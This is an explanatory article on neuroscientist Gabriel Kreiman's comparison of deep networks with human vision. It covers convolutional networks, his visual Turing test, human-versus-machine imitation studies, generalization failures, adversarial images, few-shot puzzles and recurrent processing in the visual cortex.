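# Gabriel Kreiman on how far deep networks are from brain-like intelligence

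## Kreiman's test for human-like vision and how machines have done on it

Gabriel Kreiman is a neuroscientist who studies how brains see and remember, and how well computer programs do the same things. He made his career at Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, where he taught a course on biological and computer vision for almost ten years. The course became a textbook, *Biological and Computer Vision* (2021), which aims to connect the study of the neural circuits behind sight with the engineering of machines that interpret pictures. He has since co-founded Engramme, a company that works on memory in AI and that described him as its chief executive in June 2026. Press reports differ on whether he has given up his Harvard post, but he still gave Harvard Medical School as an address on a September 2025 paper.

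Much of Kreiman's writing compares brains with deep networks, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI. He has views on both how capable these networks are and how much they resemble brains. These are separate questions, because a network may reach good answers in a way no brain does. Later evidence affects his two sets of views differently.

### How a convolutional network works

A deep network consists of simple computing units arranged in many stages. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Convolutional networks are the type that engineers built for images.

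To such a network a photograph is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first stage holds a set of small filters, each a little grid of weights, perhaps three cells by three. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. For a filter *w*, pixel values *x* and a constant *b*, the response at position (*i*, *j*) is

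y(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n)),

where the sum runs over the cells of the filter. The network then moves the same filter to the next patch, and so on across the whole picture. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive ones on its right responds wherever dark gives way to light, which is to say at a vertical edge. Next comes pooling: the network keeps, for example, only the largest response in each small neighborhood, so that the result hardly changes if the edge shifts by a pixel or two. Later stages apply new filters to these maps of responses, and the patterns they pick out grow from edges and corners to whole faces and chairs. The last stage produces a score for every category on a list. Signals pass in one direction only, from input to output, and engineers therefore call the design feedforward.

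The weights start at random. During training the network receives a labeled picture, and a formula turns its error into a single number, the loss *L*, which is large when the network gave the right label a low probability. Backpropagation then works from the last stage to the first, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

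w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η setting the size of the step. After a great many pictures the errors become rare. The weights then stay fixed, and backpropagation plays no part when the network is put to work.

Some of this design came from biology. The filters imitate neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Each of these neurons responds to a small region of the view, and many respond most strongly to a bar at one particular angle. Others, called complex cells, keep responding when the bar shifts a little, much as a pooled response does. Further along the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition, neurons respond to larger regions and more elaborate shapes, and the stacked stages follow that pattern. Backpropagation did not come from biology. TechTalks' *Understanding the differences between biological and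 computer vision*, a 2021 review of the book with an interview, notes that nobody knows whether it corresponds to anything the cortex does.

### What Kreiman granted in 2020

In the book's ninth chapter, *Toward a World with Intelligent Machines That Can Interpret the Visual World*, Kreiman is generous about what such networks had achieved. The proofs date from October 2020, so the figures describe the field at that time.

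His main benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The best networks chose the right category on their first guess slightly more than 80% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With five guesses allowed, they reached almost 95%. He says informal estimates put human accuracy between 90 and 95%, and concludes that the networks did as well as people or better. That conclusion depends on the five-guess figure, which he distrusts because a network that rates a picture of a tree as 62% likely to be an elephant and 31% likely to be a refrigerator is still counted as correct if "tree" is its fourth guess.

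The medical examples are stronger. A radiologist reads about 10,000 mammograms a year, perhaps 300,000 in a career, and a network can train on more than that. Kreiman reports that by 2020 the best networks differed from an expert no more than experts differ from each other, or from themselves when they read the same image again. Networks trained on photographs of the retina also found things that no doctor had looked for. They estimated a patient's age to within 3.5 years on average. They told men from women with an area under the curve of 0.97. This measure is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. Ophthalmologists could not tell men from women in the photographs even after hearing that the information was there. The figure for the risk of cardiovascular disease was 0.7, which is better than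 chance but much weaker. Kreiman cautions that doctors may unconsciously hold the camera a little closer to women, so the 0.97 may reflect the camera's position and nothing about the eye.

He also sees limits to these systems. A radiologist looking for a tumor will sometimes notice an unrelated problem, but a network trained to detect the tumor has no output for anything else.

### A test with no fixed question

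Kreiman's standard for human-like vision is a Turing test limited to sight. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's. In Kreiman's version, the questioner may ask any question about any image, whether it is a frame from a Disney film, a Kandinsky or a street photograph. The questions might be how many people are in the picture, whether the woman in the hat is nearer than the tree, or whether the picture is sad. The machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's.

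Kreiman tries to keep the test from measuring language ability. Someone who speaks no Chinese cannot answer questions in Chinese, however good their eyesight. So the test assumes that the questions can be put in a form the machine can handle, and the machine must have had the chance to learn what "happy" or "bicycle" refers to, as people have.

Kreiman insists on keeping the test's list of questions open. A perfect detector of one person, a friend called John, would recognize him better than his friends do but fail if asked whether he looked happy. A program that labeled every pixel in the picture as tree, car or John would fail on the same question.

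To pass Kreiman's test, a machine must answer as a person would, even when a better answer exists. One that could tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph would be recognizable as a machine, because no person can do this. A machine can therefore fail by outperforming people as well as by doing worse than them, and several of the successes Kreiman describes in his chapter would count against it.

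Kreiman's hardest example is a courtroom cartoon drawn in a few black lines on white. To get the joke, a viewer must first work out who is who. The man in the center is large, robed and raised above the others, so he is probably a judge. The man below him wears horizontal stripes and sits where a defendant sits. A third man stands behind the defendant in what looks like a uniform, so he must be a policeman. No single clue is enough to identify anyone; the viewer has to combine them and know how a court is laid out. The judge is shouting and banging his gavel. The defendant glares back at him, and the joke is that he is holding a gavel too, which defendants don't have. If the few pixels of the second gavel are erased, the drawing stops being funny. Kreiman points out that a network trained on pictures marked "funny" and "not funny" could score above chance by learning that cartoons are often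 funny, but its output would not change when the gavel was erased. A captioning program he tried in November 2018 returned only a message that it couldn't really describe line drawings.

In the TechTalks interview, Kreiman made the same point with a photograph of Barack Obama. A man stands on a scale, Obama has his foot on it too, and bystanders laugh. To explain the scene, a viewer has to know that scales measure weight, that a foot exerts a force, that people are sensitive about their weight, and that the man on the scale, unlike some of the others, isn't in on the joke. "No current architecture can do this," Kreiman said.

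In the book, Kreiman wrote that machines were "extremely far" from passing the general test and that people still beat them at most visual tasks. But he also thought the gap was "closing rapidly", and he saw no physical barrier: "If we can do it, a computer can do it too."

### The imitation experiments

Kreiman's laboratory then began to measure how well machines pass for people. For *Human or Machine?* (2022), Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues collected answers from people and 24 AI models on six tasks and showed them to 896 human judges in 21,570 trials. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues expanded the study to 37 models, 1,916 human judges and 72,191 trials in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (September 2025 text). Engramme announced in March 2026 that *Nature Human Behaviour* had accepted the expanded study.

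Three of the tasks mainly concern vision: choosing the dominant color of an image from a list, naming three things in it, and moving one's gaze over it. The other three concern language: writing a caption, giving the first word that a cue word brings to mind, and chatting. In a typical trial the judge saw one answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it; half of the answers came from people. For conversations the judge read a transcript and decided about each speaker. The later paper sums up the results as "imitation detectability",

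D = ½ [p(H|H) + p(M|M)],

where p(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges called human and p(M|M) the share of machine answers that they called machine. A value of 1 means that judges always knew, and 0.5 is what coin-tossing would give. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn to draw a boundary between two groups of examples, to act as AI judges.

| Task | Human answers called human | Machine answers called machine | D, human judges | D, trained AI judges |
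|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | far above human judges |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Dominant color | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | below human judges |
| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

(For naming objects, the 2022 paper has the AI judge recognizing 90% of machine answers and 72% of human ones, and the 2025 text has these two figures the other way round. The average is the same.)

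Human judges did little better than chance at telling machines from people. In conversations between two machines, they took Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, for a person 67% of the time, while they identified real people talking to each other as human 64% of the time. Judges did not improve significantly when told after each practice trial whether they had been right, although a group of 33 AI experts spotted machine answers more often than other judges.

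Some of this closeness reflects how little information the judges had. A single color word reveals almost nothing about who chose it, and a crude formula that sorts the pixels by color passed for human on about a third of its answers. The eye-movement task is an even weaker test. When Zhang and colleagues pasted identical gaze paths onto different images, judges did no better than 50%, so they were evidently not relating the gaze to the scene. They did catch absurd paths, such as a gaze stuck on one random spot, 82% of the time.

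The claim that even simple AI judges beat people also needs qualifying, because those judges had trained on many labeled answers and the people had not. When the researchers limited the AI judges to the handful of examples that human judges received, people stayed ahead on captions and caught up on conversation, while the AI judges kept their lead on word associations, object naming and eye movements. Many of the machine answers therefore differ statistically from human ones, but an AI judge usually needs many examples to detect the difference.

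Results changed sharply once judges could ask their own questions. In a live version, each judge questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo side by side for up to 20 exchanges, and judges identified the machine every time. It refused certain topics, handled technical chemistry too easily and typed at the wrong pace. When 28 judges faced Meta's Llama 3 70B with its safeguards switched off, they made some mistakes, but did better the longer they talked. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a separate live test of a newer model, GPT-4.5. Judges took it for the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona to play, and much less often without one. The perfect score in Kreiman's laboratory therefore reflects one model and its setup more than machines in general.

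None of these experiments is the Turing test for vision, in which a person can ask any question about any picture. The live tests let the questioner choose the questions but involved only text, and the vision tasks fixed the question in advance.

### One network, many tasks

In 2021 it was natural to test a vision system with a fixed question, because each system did one job. Kreiman told TechTalks that engineers could build one network to count objects, another to describe their colors and another for their interactions, but "we do not have networks that can do all of these things simultaneously." He called existing question-answering systems rather primitive.

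That description was fair then but is now out of date. General vision-language models are single networks that accept any image and any typed question. In a paper from Kreiman's own laboratory, Zhang and colleagues gave one such model, ChatGPT-4o, all six tasks without training it for any of them. Its detectability ranged from 0.44 for naming objects to 0.56 for eye movements. A value below 0.5 means judges were wrong more often than right.

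The Obama claim is also out of date. People now routinely ask general models to explain why a photograph is funny, and much of the knowledge Kreiman listed, about scales, vanity and practical jokes, is available in the text used to train these models. He partly foresaw this in the same interview, where he expected "major exciting efforts" to bring language and logic into vision models. But the photograph has become a poor test, because people have explained it in print many times, including in that interview, and a model may have been trained on one of those explanations. A new photograph would be better evidence. So would showing the model the cartoon with and without the gavel and checking whether its explanation of the joke changes.

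A machine can also describe a picture correctly without seeing it as people do. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 described an image accurately but missed some of what made it striking to human viewers. The captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard accuracy measures, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. Conversely, a machine that mistakes a half-hidden dog for a wolf imitates a person perfectly if the person makes the same mistake.

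### Same answers, different machinery

A model that passed Kreiman's test in full might still not work like a brain, because the test compares only answers, and many different mechanisms can produce the same answers. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with a machine that could pass a Turing test by looking up each reply in a large enough table. The color formula is a limited but real example. It passes for a person on a third of its answers, yet nobody thinks people judge color by running it. Kreiman limits his own claim accordingly, saying that a machine that passed would interpret images as humans do "from a behavioral standpoint".

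The opposite error is also possible. A machine that reads bar codes or retinas better than any person fails to imitate people, but that doesn't make it less capable. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI center at the University of Cambridge, describes an August 2026 article in *Science* against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

To learn whether a network resembles a brain, researchers have to compare the internal activity of both. They show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or a person, record the activity of the artificial units and of the neurons, and measure how well one predicts the other. A good overall score can mislead, because some parts of the network may have no counterpart in the brain. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a method for finding out which parts "truly match brain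 activity", in the words of the neuroscientist Kohitij Kar. This matters for his group's research on autism, which uses models of the typical brain as its baseline. A model that gave the right answers by a process unlike the brain's would be a poor baseline for comparison with patients.

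## Why high test scores can overstate what a network has learned

A network can also get the right answers by a method that works on one set of pictures and fails on another. Kreiman discusses this problem at length in his ninth chapter, and much of his criticism concerns how researchers test networks.

Researchers usually collect a large set of labeled pictures, set some aside at random as a test, train the network on the rest and report its accuracy on the test pictures. This guards against a network that has merely memorized its training pictures. But Kreiman points out that nobody has settled how different the two sets should be. If two pictures are identical and chance puts one in each set, a correct answer on the test picture doesn't show that the network has done more than memorize. The same is true if the pictures differ by a single pixel or one has had its edge trimmed.

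Photographers' habits cause a subtler form of the problem. About a million tourists visit the Leaning Tower of Pisa each year. Many arrive by the same streets and stop at the same spots, and they tend to photograph the whole tower, with grass around it, on a sunny day. A random split puts these similar photos in both the training and test sets, so a network may recognize the tower with high accuracy on the test but miss it in a picture that a drone took in the rain. Omelets pose the same problem because people photograph them on plates, in kitchen light, and almost never hanging from a tree branch.

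In symbols, let *P* be the source of the pictures and *f*(*x*) the network's label for picture *x*, whose true label is *y*. The accuracy is

A(P) = Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

A random split gives a fair estimate of A(P), but it puts no limit on how far accuracy may drop for another source *Q*, such as pictures from drones. Kreiman calls success on *P* interpolation and success on *Q* extrapolation, or out-of-distribution generalization. He admits that the line between them is vague, because "distribution" has no precise meaning here. He also doesn't think every product needs to extrapolate. Facebook could tag the tower correctly 99% of the time and accept missing an occasional aerial view, but a self-driving car has to detect a cow on the highway, even if one rarely appears.

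### Blue for swimming, green for soccer

Kreiman's clearest example is UCF101, a collection of videos of 101 human actions. A single frame with many blue pixels probably shows the breaststroke, and one with many green pixels probably shows someone juggling a soccer ball, so a program that only counts colors can beat chance without understanding the actions. Kreiman concludes that whenever a program beats chance from raw pixels, the task is probably too easy and the training and test pictures are too alike.

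The rule catches crude cues but can miss finer ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) drew figures with either closed or open outlines and tried to match the two kinds statistically. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, scored 99.95% on new drawings of the same kind, while people scored 88%. When the researchers changed the color or thickness of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance. People who saw white lines instead of black still scored 91%. A second network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached almost 90% on the original task, largely by finding loose ends on short lines, a cue the researchers had left in by accident. ResNet-50 apparently used some other cue, because it kept working when this one became unreliable.

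General vision-language models also take shortcuts. *BabyVision* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge with pictures, without receiving the pictures. Gemini 3 Pro has since reached 92.8%. That is a large advance, but someone would have to run the same model without the pictures to learn how much of it depends on sight. This check serves the same purpose for question answering as Kreiman's pixel rule for classification.

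### Drinking, reading and sitting

In *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?*, Jacquot, Ying and Kreiman (2020) tried to build a test without incidental cues that give away the answer. It posed three yes-or-no questions, which were whether the person in a photograph was drinking, reading or sitting. A simple linear classifier given only the raw pixels beat chance on photographs from the internet. In those photographs, babies appeared among the people drinking but not among those who weren't, and people who were sitting tended to be indoors.

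So the researchers took their own photographs in pairs. In each drinking pair, the same person held the same cup in the same place but was drinking in only one picture. For reading, they changed the direction of the person's gaze, and for sitting, they changed the person's posture. Three people labeled every picture with no time limit, and the researchers kept only the pictures on which all three agreed.

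The team then trained AlexNet, an early and influential convolutional network, 100 times on different random portions of the pictures. They removed the pictures it most often classified correctly until its accuracy fell close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Between 2,116 and 2,524 pictures remained for each action, half of them showing the action. No one appeared in both the training and test pictures. The researchers retrained six well-known networks on this set. They also tried programs that first located the person's joints, or objects such as cups and books, and then used those to classify the action.

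| Action | People, after 0.8 seconds | Best retrained network | Best program using located bodies and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 90.3% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| Reading | 90.7% | 56.7% | 62.8% |
| Sitting | 94.1% | 66.1% | 76.8% |

The design of this comparison favors people over the networks. The researchers removed pictures that one convolutional network classified easily, then tested closely related networks. They also removed pictures on which the three labelers disagreed and excluded 8 of the 54 participants for unusually low scores, which favored the human side. The exact size of the gap therefore means little. For sitting, it nearly closes when people see the picture for only a twentieth of a second and score 79.7%. Jacquot and colleagues warn that their results do not rule out a convolutional network that could match people on these pictures.

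The scores are for networks from 2020. In a newer comparison, *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, one vision transformer, a type of network that relates patches across the whole image, was better at recognizing drills, plungers and safety pins than people who saw the images briefly. People were still clearly better on baskets, plates and vases. Newer models also improve on tasks that researchers pick because models fail them. In the three sets of scores in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 42, 71 and 65, and GPT-5.5 scored about 56, 85 and 84. Jacquot and colleagues made the drinking photographs public in 2020, so anyone testing a general model on them now would first need to check whether they were in its training data.

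### Changing what the network trains on

Kreiman's laboratory also tried to improve the training images. In *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) observe that a web collection typically shows each scene once, with an object in the middle, whereas a child sees a few rooms over and over, in changing light and from many angles, with every object in its surroundings.

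To imitate this, the researchers rendered computer images of 1,288 reconstructed rooms. They varied the lighting, the surface materials or the viewpoint, and made five non-overlapping sets of images for each. For example, they divided 250 materials into five groups of 50. They always kept one set out of training and used it as the test. They drew the training images from one to four of the other sets but kept the total number of images the same, so any gain had to come from variety.

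With four sets instead of one, a standard convolutional network's accuracy rose from 64% to 89% on unseen materials, from 85% to 94% on unseen lighting and from 63% to 73% on unseen viewpoints. Madan and colleagues then built a network with two inputs, one for the object and one for the whole room, which reached 94%, 98% and 83% on the same three tests. When they blurred the room heavily, its accuracy on unseen materials fell to 83%.

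Rotating, rescaling or recoloring existing pictures helped less than real variety in materials and lighting. Networks trained on one kind of variety and tested on another (for example, trained with varied lighting and tested on new materials) were usually at least ten points less accurate than networks trained on the kind being tested. This limits what the experiment can show. If a network copes with new materials only after training on many materials, that training has filled the gap in its experience, and the test is closer to interpolation.

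In a harder test, the team trained networks only on synthetic images and tested them on real photographs. The team's own network scored 69%, and the best alternative scored 51%. The alternative lacked both the varied images and the two-input design, so the 18-point gap doesn't show how much each contributed. The photographs also came from the same collection of scanned rooms that the synthetic images reproduce.

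Much larger models still have trouble with real images. *MarrBench* (2026) tests general models on classic vision tasks, such as outlining every gland in a microscope image. The top model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.2 out of 100 overall but only 40.8 on the tasks with real images, and all ten models did worse on those than on the tasks with computer-generated images. The two groups contain different tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. But on one retinal task, where the best general model scored 18.8, a specialized network scored 97.5, so a machine can do that task well.

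### Corn and snorkel

Kreiman's book prints two pictures of corn that look identical. A network labels the first "corn" and the second "snorkel". The second is an adversarial image, one that somebody has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The usual method resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels *x* change:

x ← x − η · ∂L(x, snorkel)/∂x,

where *L* is the loss the network would have if "snorkel" were the right answer. Each step shifts the pixels in whatever direction makes that answer more likely. A few small steps can be enough, and a person sees no change.

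Kreiman finds it unsurprising that such images exist. Any system that must choose between two labels has a boundary between them, and a tiny change to an image near that boundary can flip the answer, just as one step can take a traveler from one state into another. He is more interested in how differently people and networks place the boundary. In his Turing test for vision, a machine's answer to the altered corn image would immediately reveal that it was a machine.

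Kreiman also concedes that visual illusions are adversarial images for people. He says images that fool people are harder to make because nobody can calculate the gradient for a brain. An attacker has a complete description of the network but almost none of the brain, so the number of tricks known for each is weak evidence of which sees better. The corn example is better evidence of whether networks see as people do. Some images fool only networks and others fool only people, so the two must differ in how they see.

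General models have also shown the opposite fault. *BabyVision* cites a 2024 study in which they failed to tell apart images that look plainly different to people.

### Same or different

Kreiman's other examples concern few-shot learning, which is learning a category or rule from a handful of cases. He uses a set of 23 puzzles from 2011 in which the solver must sort simple line drawings by an unstated rule. One rule is whether two shapes are the same, and another is whether one shape lies inside the other.

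Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine small convolutional networks on every puzzle. The networks learned many rules about position but did badly on rules about sameness. In the hardest puzzle, the two shapes must be mirror images across a line midway between them. People had needed about six examples to find this rule, but the best network was not clearly above chance after a million.

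A second experiment used the same images to test whether networks could learn to tell if the shapes lay side by side or one above the other, and if any two matched. The networks always learned to judge the arrangement, but when the images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half the training runs on matching never did better than guessing. Ricci and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to subtract one region from another, using a separate template for each arrangement of the shapes. A larger image allows many more arrangements, so the network would keep adding templates without learning the general rule for whether shapes match.

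Kreiman cited these results as a limit of current models, but newer networks were already overcoming it. The review *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* reports that researchers in 2019 solved four of the puzzles, including the mirror-image one, with more than 95% accuracy, using 400,000 training images. Funke and colleagues then reached high accuracy on all 23 with 28,000 images, using an ordinary ResNet-50 that had first trained on ImageNet. The networks that failed had at most six layers. These puzzles also have a shortcut. The review describes a method that solved many of the sameness puzzles from only 20 images by measuring the regular pattern that a repeated shape leaves in a picture.

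High accuracy on more drawings of the same kind is still interpolation. A stricter test asks whether a network that has learned "same" from one type of shape can apply it to another, and earlier networks often could not. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, took the small networks of the earlier studies and changed only the training method. Ordinary training looks for weights φ that make the total loss over all tasks *t* small:

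minimize Σ L_t(φ).

Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that give a small loss after a brief round of practice on each task:

minimize Σ L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)),

where α sets the size of the practice step. Here each task was one type of shape. The network practiced on four to ten labeled drawings and then had to judge three more.

With ordinary training on the same drawings, the networks mostly performed near chance. The six-layer network did better with meta-learning, even when tested on a type of shape it had not seen in training. It was right about 95% of the time on seven of the ten types and less often on the other three. The 2018 failure was therefore due at least as much to the training method as to the network's design.

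### Blue cylinders and unfamiliar games

Kreiman's last example is CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders with questions about their size, color and position. Johnson, Li and colleagues (*CLEVR*, 2016) created it because models could exploit biases in the existing question sets to answer without reasoning. In one version, all the training cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and all the training cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes swap colors. A network that has learned color and shape separately should be able to handle a blue cylinder even though it saw none in training.

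Kreiman wrote that the networks "failed to generalize". The accuracy of the model in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) fell from 97.35% to 83.50%, a substantial drop, though it still answered most questions correctly. The average may hide worse results on the questions that depend on the new pairings. This test is hard to repeat on a current general model because nobody can keep blue cylinders out of training data on that scale.

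The best current evidence on learning new rules comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet devised. In the second version, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the change that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03%.

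The third version consists of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only its notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The difference between the two scores shows that a test can also understate ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model.

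This kind of learning also does not require new weights. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56 on the games with an openly available model that did not train on them. The model tried moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out.

Kreiman's point about rules and few examples no longer describes what machines can do. His question about *P* and *Q* still applies, because the hidden puzzles have the same format as the public ones contestants practice on. Simple grids also test the ability to find rules much more than they test sight.

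### What people have already seen

Kreiman doubts that people would do better with the same training as a network. A network that has learned to recognize ants and snakes as animals might fail on a bird. Any person would recognize the bird as an animal, but a fair comparison needs someone who has seen no animals except ants and snakes, and those only in still pictures. Kreiman finds it hard to imagine what such a person would understand by "animal".

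Funke and colleagues object to the same-or-different comparison on similar grounds. The people who needed six examples had been looking at things all their lives, so six understates how many examples they had learned from. A result in Ricci and colleagues' paper weakens this objection, because newborn ducklings, which have hardly seen anything, can learn sameness from a single example. Evolution may have prepared their brains for the task, but that would be a difference in what ducklings and networks start with, which a count of examples cannot measure. Current general models also start with a great deal, since they train on huge amounts of text and images before they are tested on a new puzzle.

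Human experts are also limited by what they were trained on. Kreiman expects that radiologists who learned to find tumors in mammograms of white women in their fifties may do worse on other groups, and he notes that people best recognize faces from the ethnic groups they grew up among. Madan and colleagues add that people struggle when they first try to read bar codes or diagnose medical scans. To test extrapolation fairly in either people or networks, researchers first need a record of what those people or networks have already seen.

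## Feedback, time and context in the brain and in networks

Brains and networks also differ in their wiring, and Kreiman stresses this difference more than any other. In a convolutional network, signals run one way, from the pixels to the answer. The visual cortex also has recurrent connections, which are either horizontal, between neurons in the same area, or top-down, from later areas to earlier ones. In a 2015 lecture, *Computational Roles of Neural Feedback*, Kreiman said that a neuron in the primary visual cortex has more horizontal and top-down inputs than forward inputs from the eyes. On a 2023 panel at CBMM, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he listed these connections among the things missing from current networks and also cited a "complete lack of dynamics".

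Backpropagation does not fill this gap, because it adjusts the weights only during training. Top-down signals in the brain change how neurons respond to a picture while the person is still looking at it.

In an interview with TechTalks, Kreiman said that horizontal connections "may be critical for certain computations such as pattern completion", which means working out a whole object from its visible parts. He said top-down connections are "probably essential" for prediction, attention and the use of context. His laboratory has run experiments on pattern completion, context and the attention that guides a search.

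### Early and late seeing

Kreiman and Serre (2020), in *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, divide seeing into two phases, a division they call "only an approximation". For roughly the first 150 milliseconds, signals mostly move forward and produce a coarse description of the scene, enough for quick judgments such as whether a picture shows an animal. Horizontal and top-down signals then refine the description.

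An experiment from Kreiman's lecture suggests how rough the approximation is. Richard Born's laboratory at Harvard Medical School cooled two areas just beyond the primary visual cortex in monkeys. The cold largely silenced those areas, so they sent little feedback. Neurons in the primary visual cortex still preferred the same angles, and the start of their response did not change. But their activity began to differ from normal about 60 milliseconds after the picture appeared, only some 10 milliseconds into the response. These neurons normally respond less when a pattern spreads well beyond the small region each one covers, and this suppression weakened with so little feedback.

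In this area, then, feedback arrives early in the supposedly feedforward phase. The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a similar objection on the CBMM panel, saying there is already massive feedback within the first 200 milliseconds.

### Completing hidden objects

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues combined tests on volunteers, recordings from patients and a computer model. They took 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles and hid all but a few randomly placed patches of each. Volunteers saw a picture for 25 to 150 milliseconds and chose one of the five categories. They were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible, compared with 20% for guessing. People also did well with partly hidden shapes of a kind they had never seen.

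In some trials, a patch of visual noise called a mask replaced the picture. The mask is meant to disrupt the slower recurrent signals after the first feedforward sweep has passed. It affected recognition of whole objects only at the shortest exposure, but it sharply reduced accuracy on partial objects at exposures of up to 100 milliseconds. A mask can also disrupt feedforward processing, but an earlier study, *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), argues that this happens only at much shorter intervals than the ones it tested.

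The recordings came from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. Responses to partial objects arrived about 50 milliseconds later than responses to whole ones, and the delay varied with which parts were visible. For two partial views of the same object, one electrode's signal peaked at 206 and 248 milliseconds. Tang and colleagues then showed 650 of these pictures to 33 other people. The mask impaired recognition more for pictures that had produced slower responses, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation is modest and comes from only two electrodes, although it compares single recordings in one group of people with behavior in another. The delay leaves time for recurrent processing but doesn't show which connections carry it out.

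For the model, the researchers started with AlexNet, the early convolutional network. They trained a classifier on its responses to whole objects and tested it on partial ones. It did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. They then connected the 4,096 units of one late stage to each other and let their activity change over time:

h(t) = satlins(W h(t − 1)).

Here *h*(*t*) lists the activity of the units at step *t*, *W* holds the weights of the new connections, and "satlins" limits each value to between −1 and 1. The researchers calculated *W* using only the whole objects, so that the activity for a whole object stays the same from one step to the next.

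An invented example with three units shows how the rule restores a pattern. A whole chair produces the activity (1, 1, −1). The weight between two units, or between a unit and itself, is half the product of their values in this pattern. Units therefore push each other toward the same sign if their values in the pattern match, and toward opposite signs if they differ. A half-hidden chair starts the network at (1, 1, 1), with the third unit wrong. In the first step, the first two units each receive ½(1 + 1 − 1) = 0.5, and the third receives ½(−1 − 1 + 1) = −0.5, so it already has the right sign. The second step gives (0.75, 0.75, −0.75). The third gives values of 1.125 and −1.125, which "satlins" trims to (1, 1, −1), the pattern for the whole chair. Further steps do not change it. The real model stored many objects, so a fragment could also lead it to settle into the wrong object's pattern.

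The added connections raised accuracy on partial objects to 57%, significantly above the same network without them. The mask also lowered the model's accuracy, which was 58% when the mask came after 256 steps but 37% when it came after two. This resembles the effect on people, though nobody knows how many milliseconds one step represents.

The comparison depends on training the networks only on whole objects. Kreiman and Serre acknowledge that feedforward networks can handle heavily hidden objects after extensive training on those same objects. The experiment therefore shows that recurrence helped one network extrapolate from whole objects to partial ones. Tang and colleagues say it does not rule out a feedforward network that could do the same.

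Stronger evidence that brains use recurrence this way comes from mice. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes an experiment on illusory contours, edges that an animal or person perceives when a picture shows only fragments of them. The researchers used light to activate the neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to such contours. This produced the completed pattern of activity in that area while the mice were seeing nothing. The result supports Kreiman's idea about horizontal connections, but an illusory edge is much simpler than a hidden face. For hidden objects, Kreiman and Serre also cite evidence of top-down signals from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, so completion probably does not depend on horizontal connections alone.

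### Objects in the wrong place

Context helps people recognize objects that they could not identify in isolation. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, ran ten experiments online with 80 people in each. In most of them, participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and typed one word to name a marked object. People named 14% of the smallest objects correctly when the surroundings were removed, and they were 4.7 times as accurate when they saw the full photograph. The surroundings helped little with the largest objects, which were easy to recognize without them.

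Seeing the background for only 25 milliseconds before the object appeared was enough to help people recognize the object. A mask after 50 to 100 milliseconds reduced this benefit but did not change recognition of isolated objects, which suggests that people use context partly through later, recurrent processing.

The researchers also cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other scenes, some suitable and some not. To model the results, they built CATNet, which processes the object and the full scene with a convolutional network and passes both to a recurrent part. Over several steps, the recurrent part shifts its attention around the picture and revises its answer.

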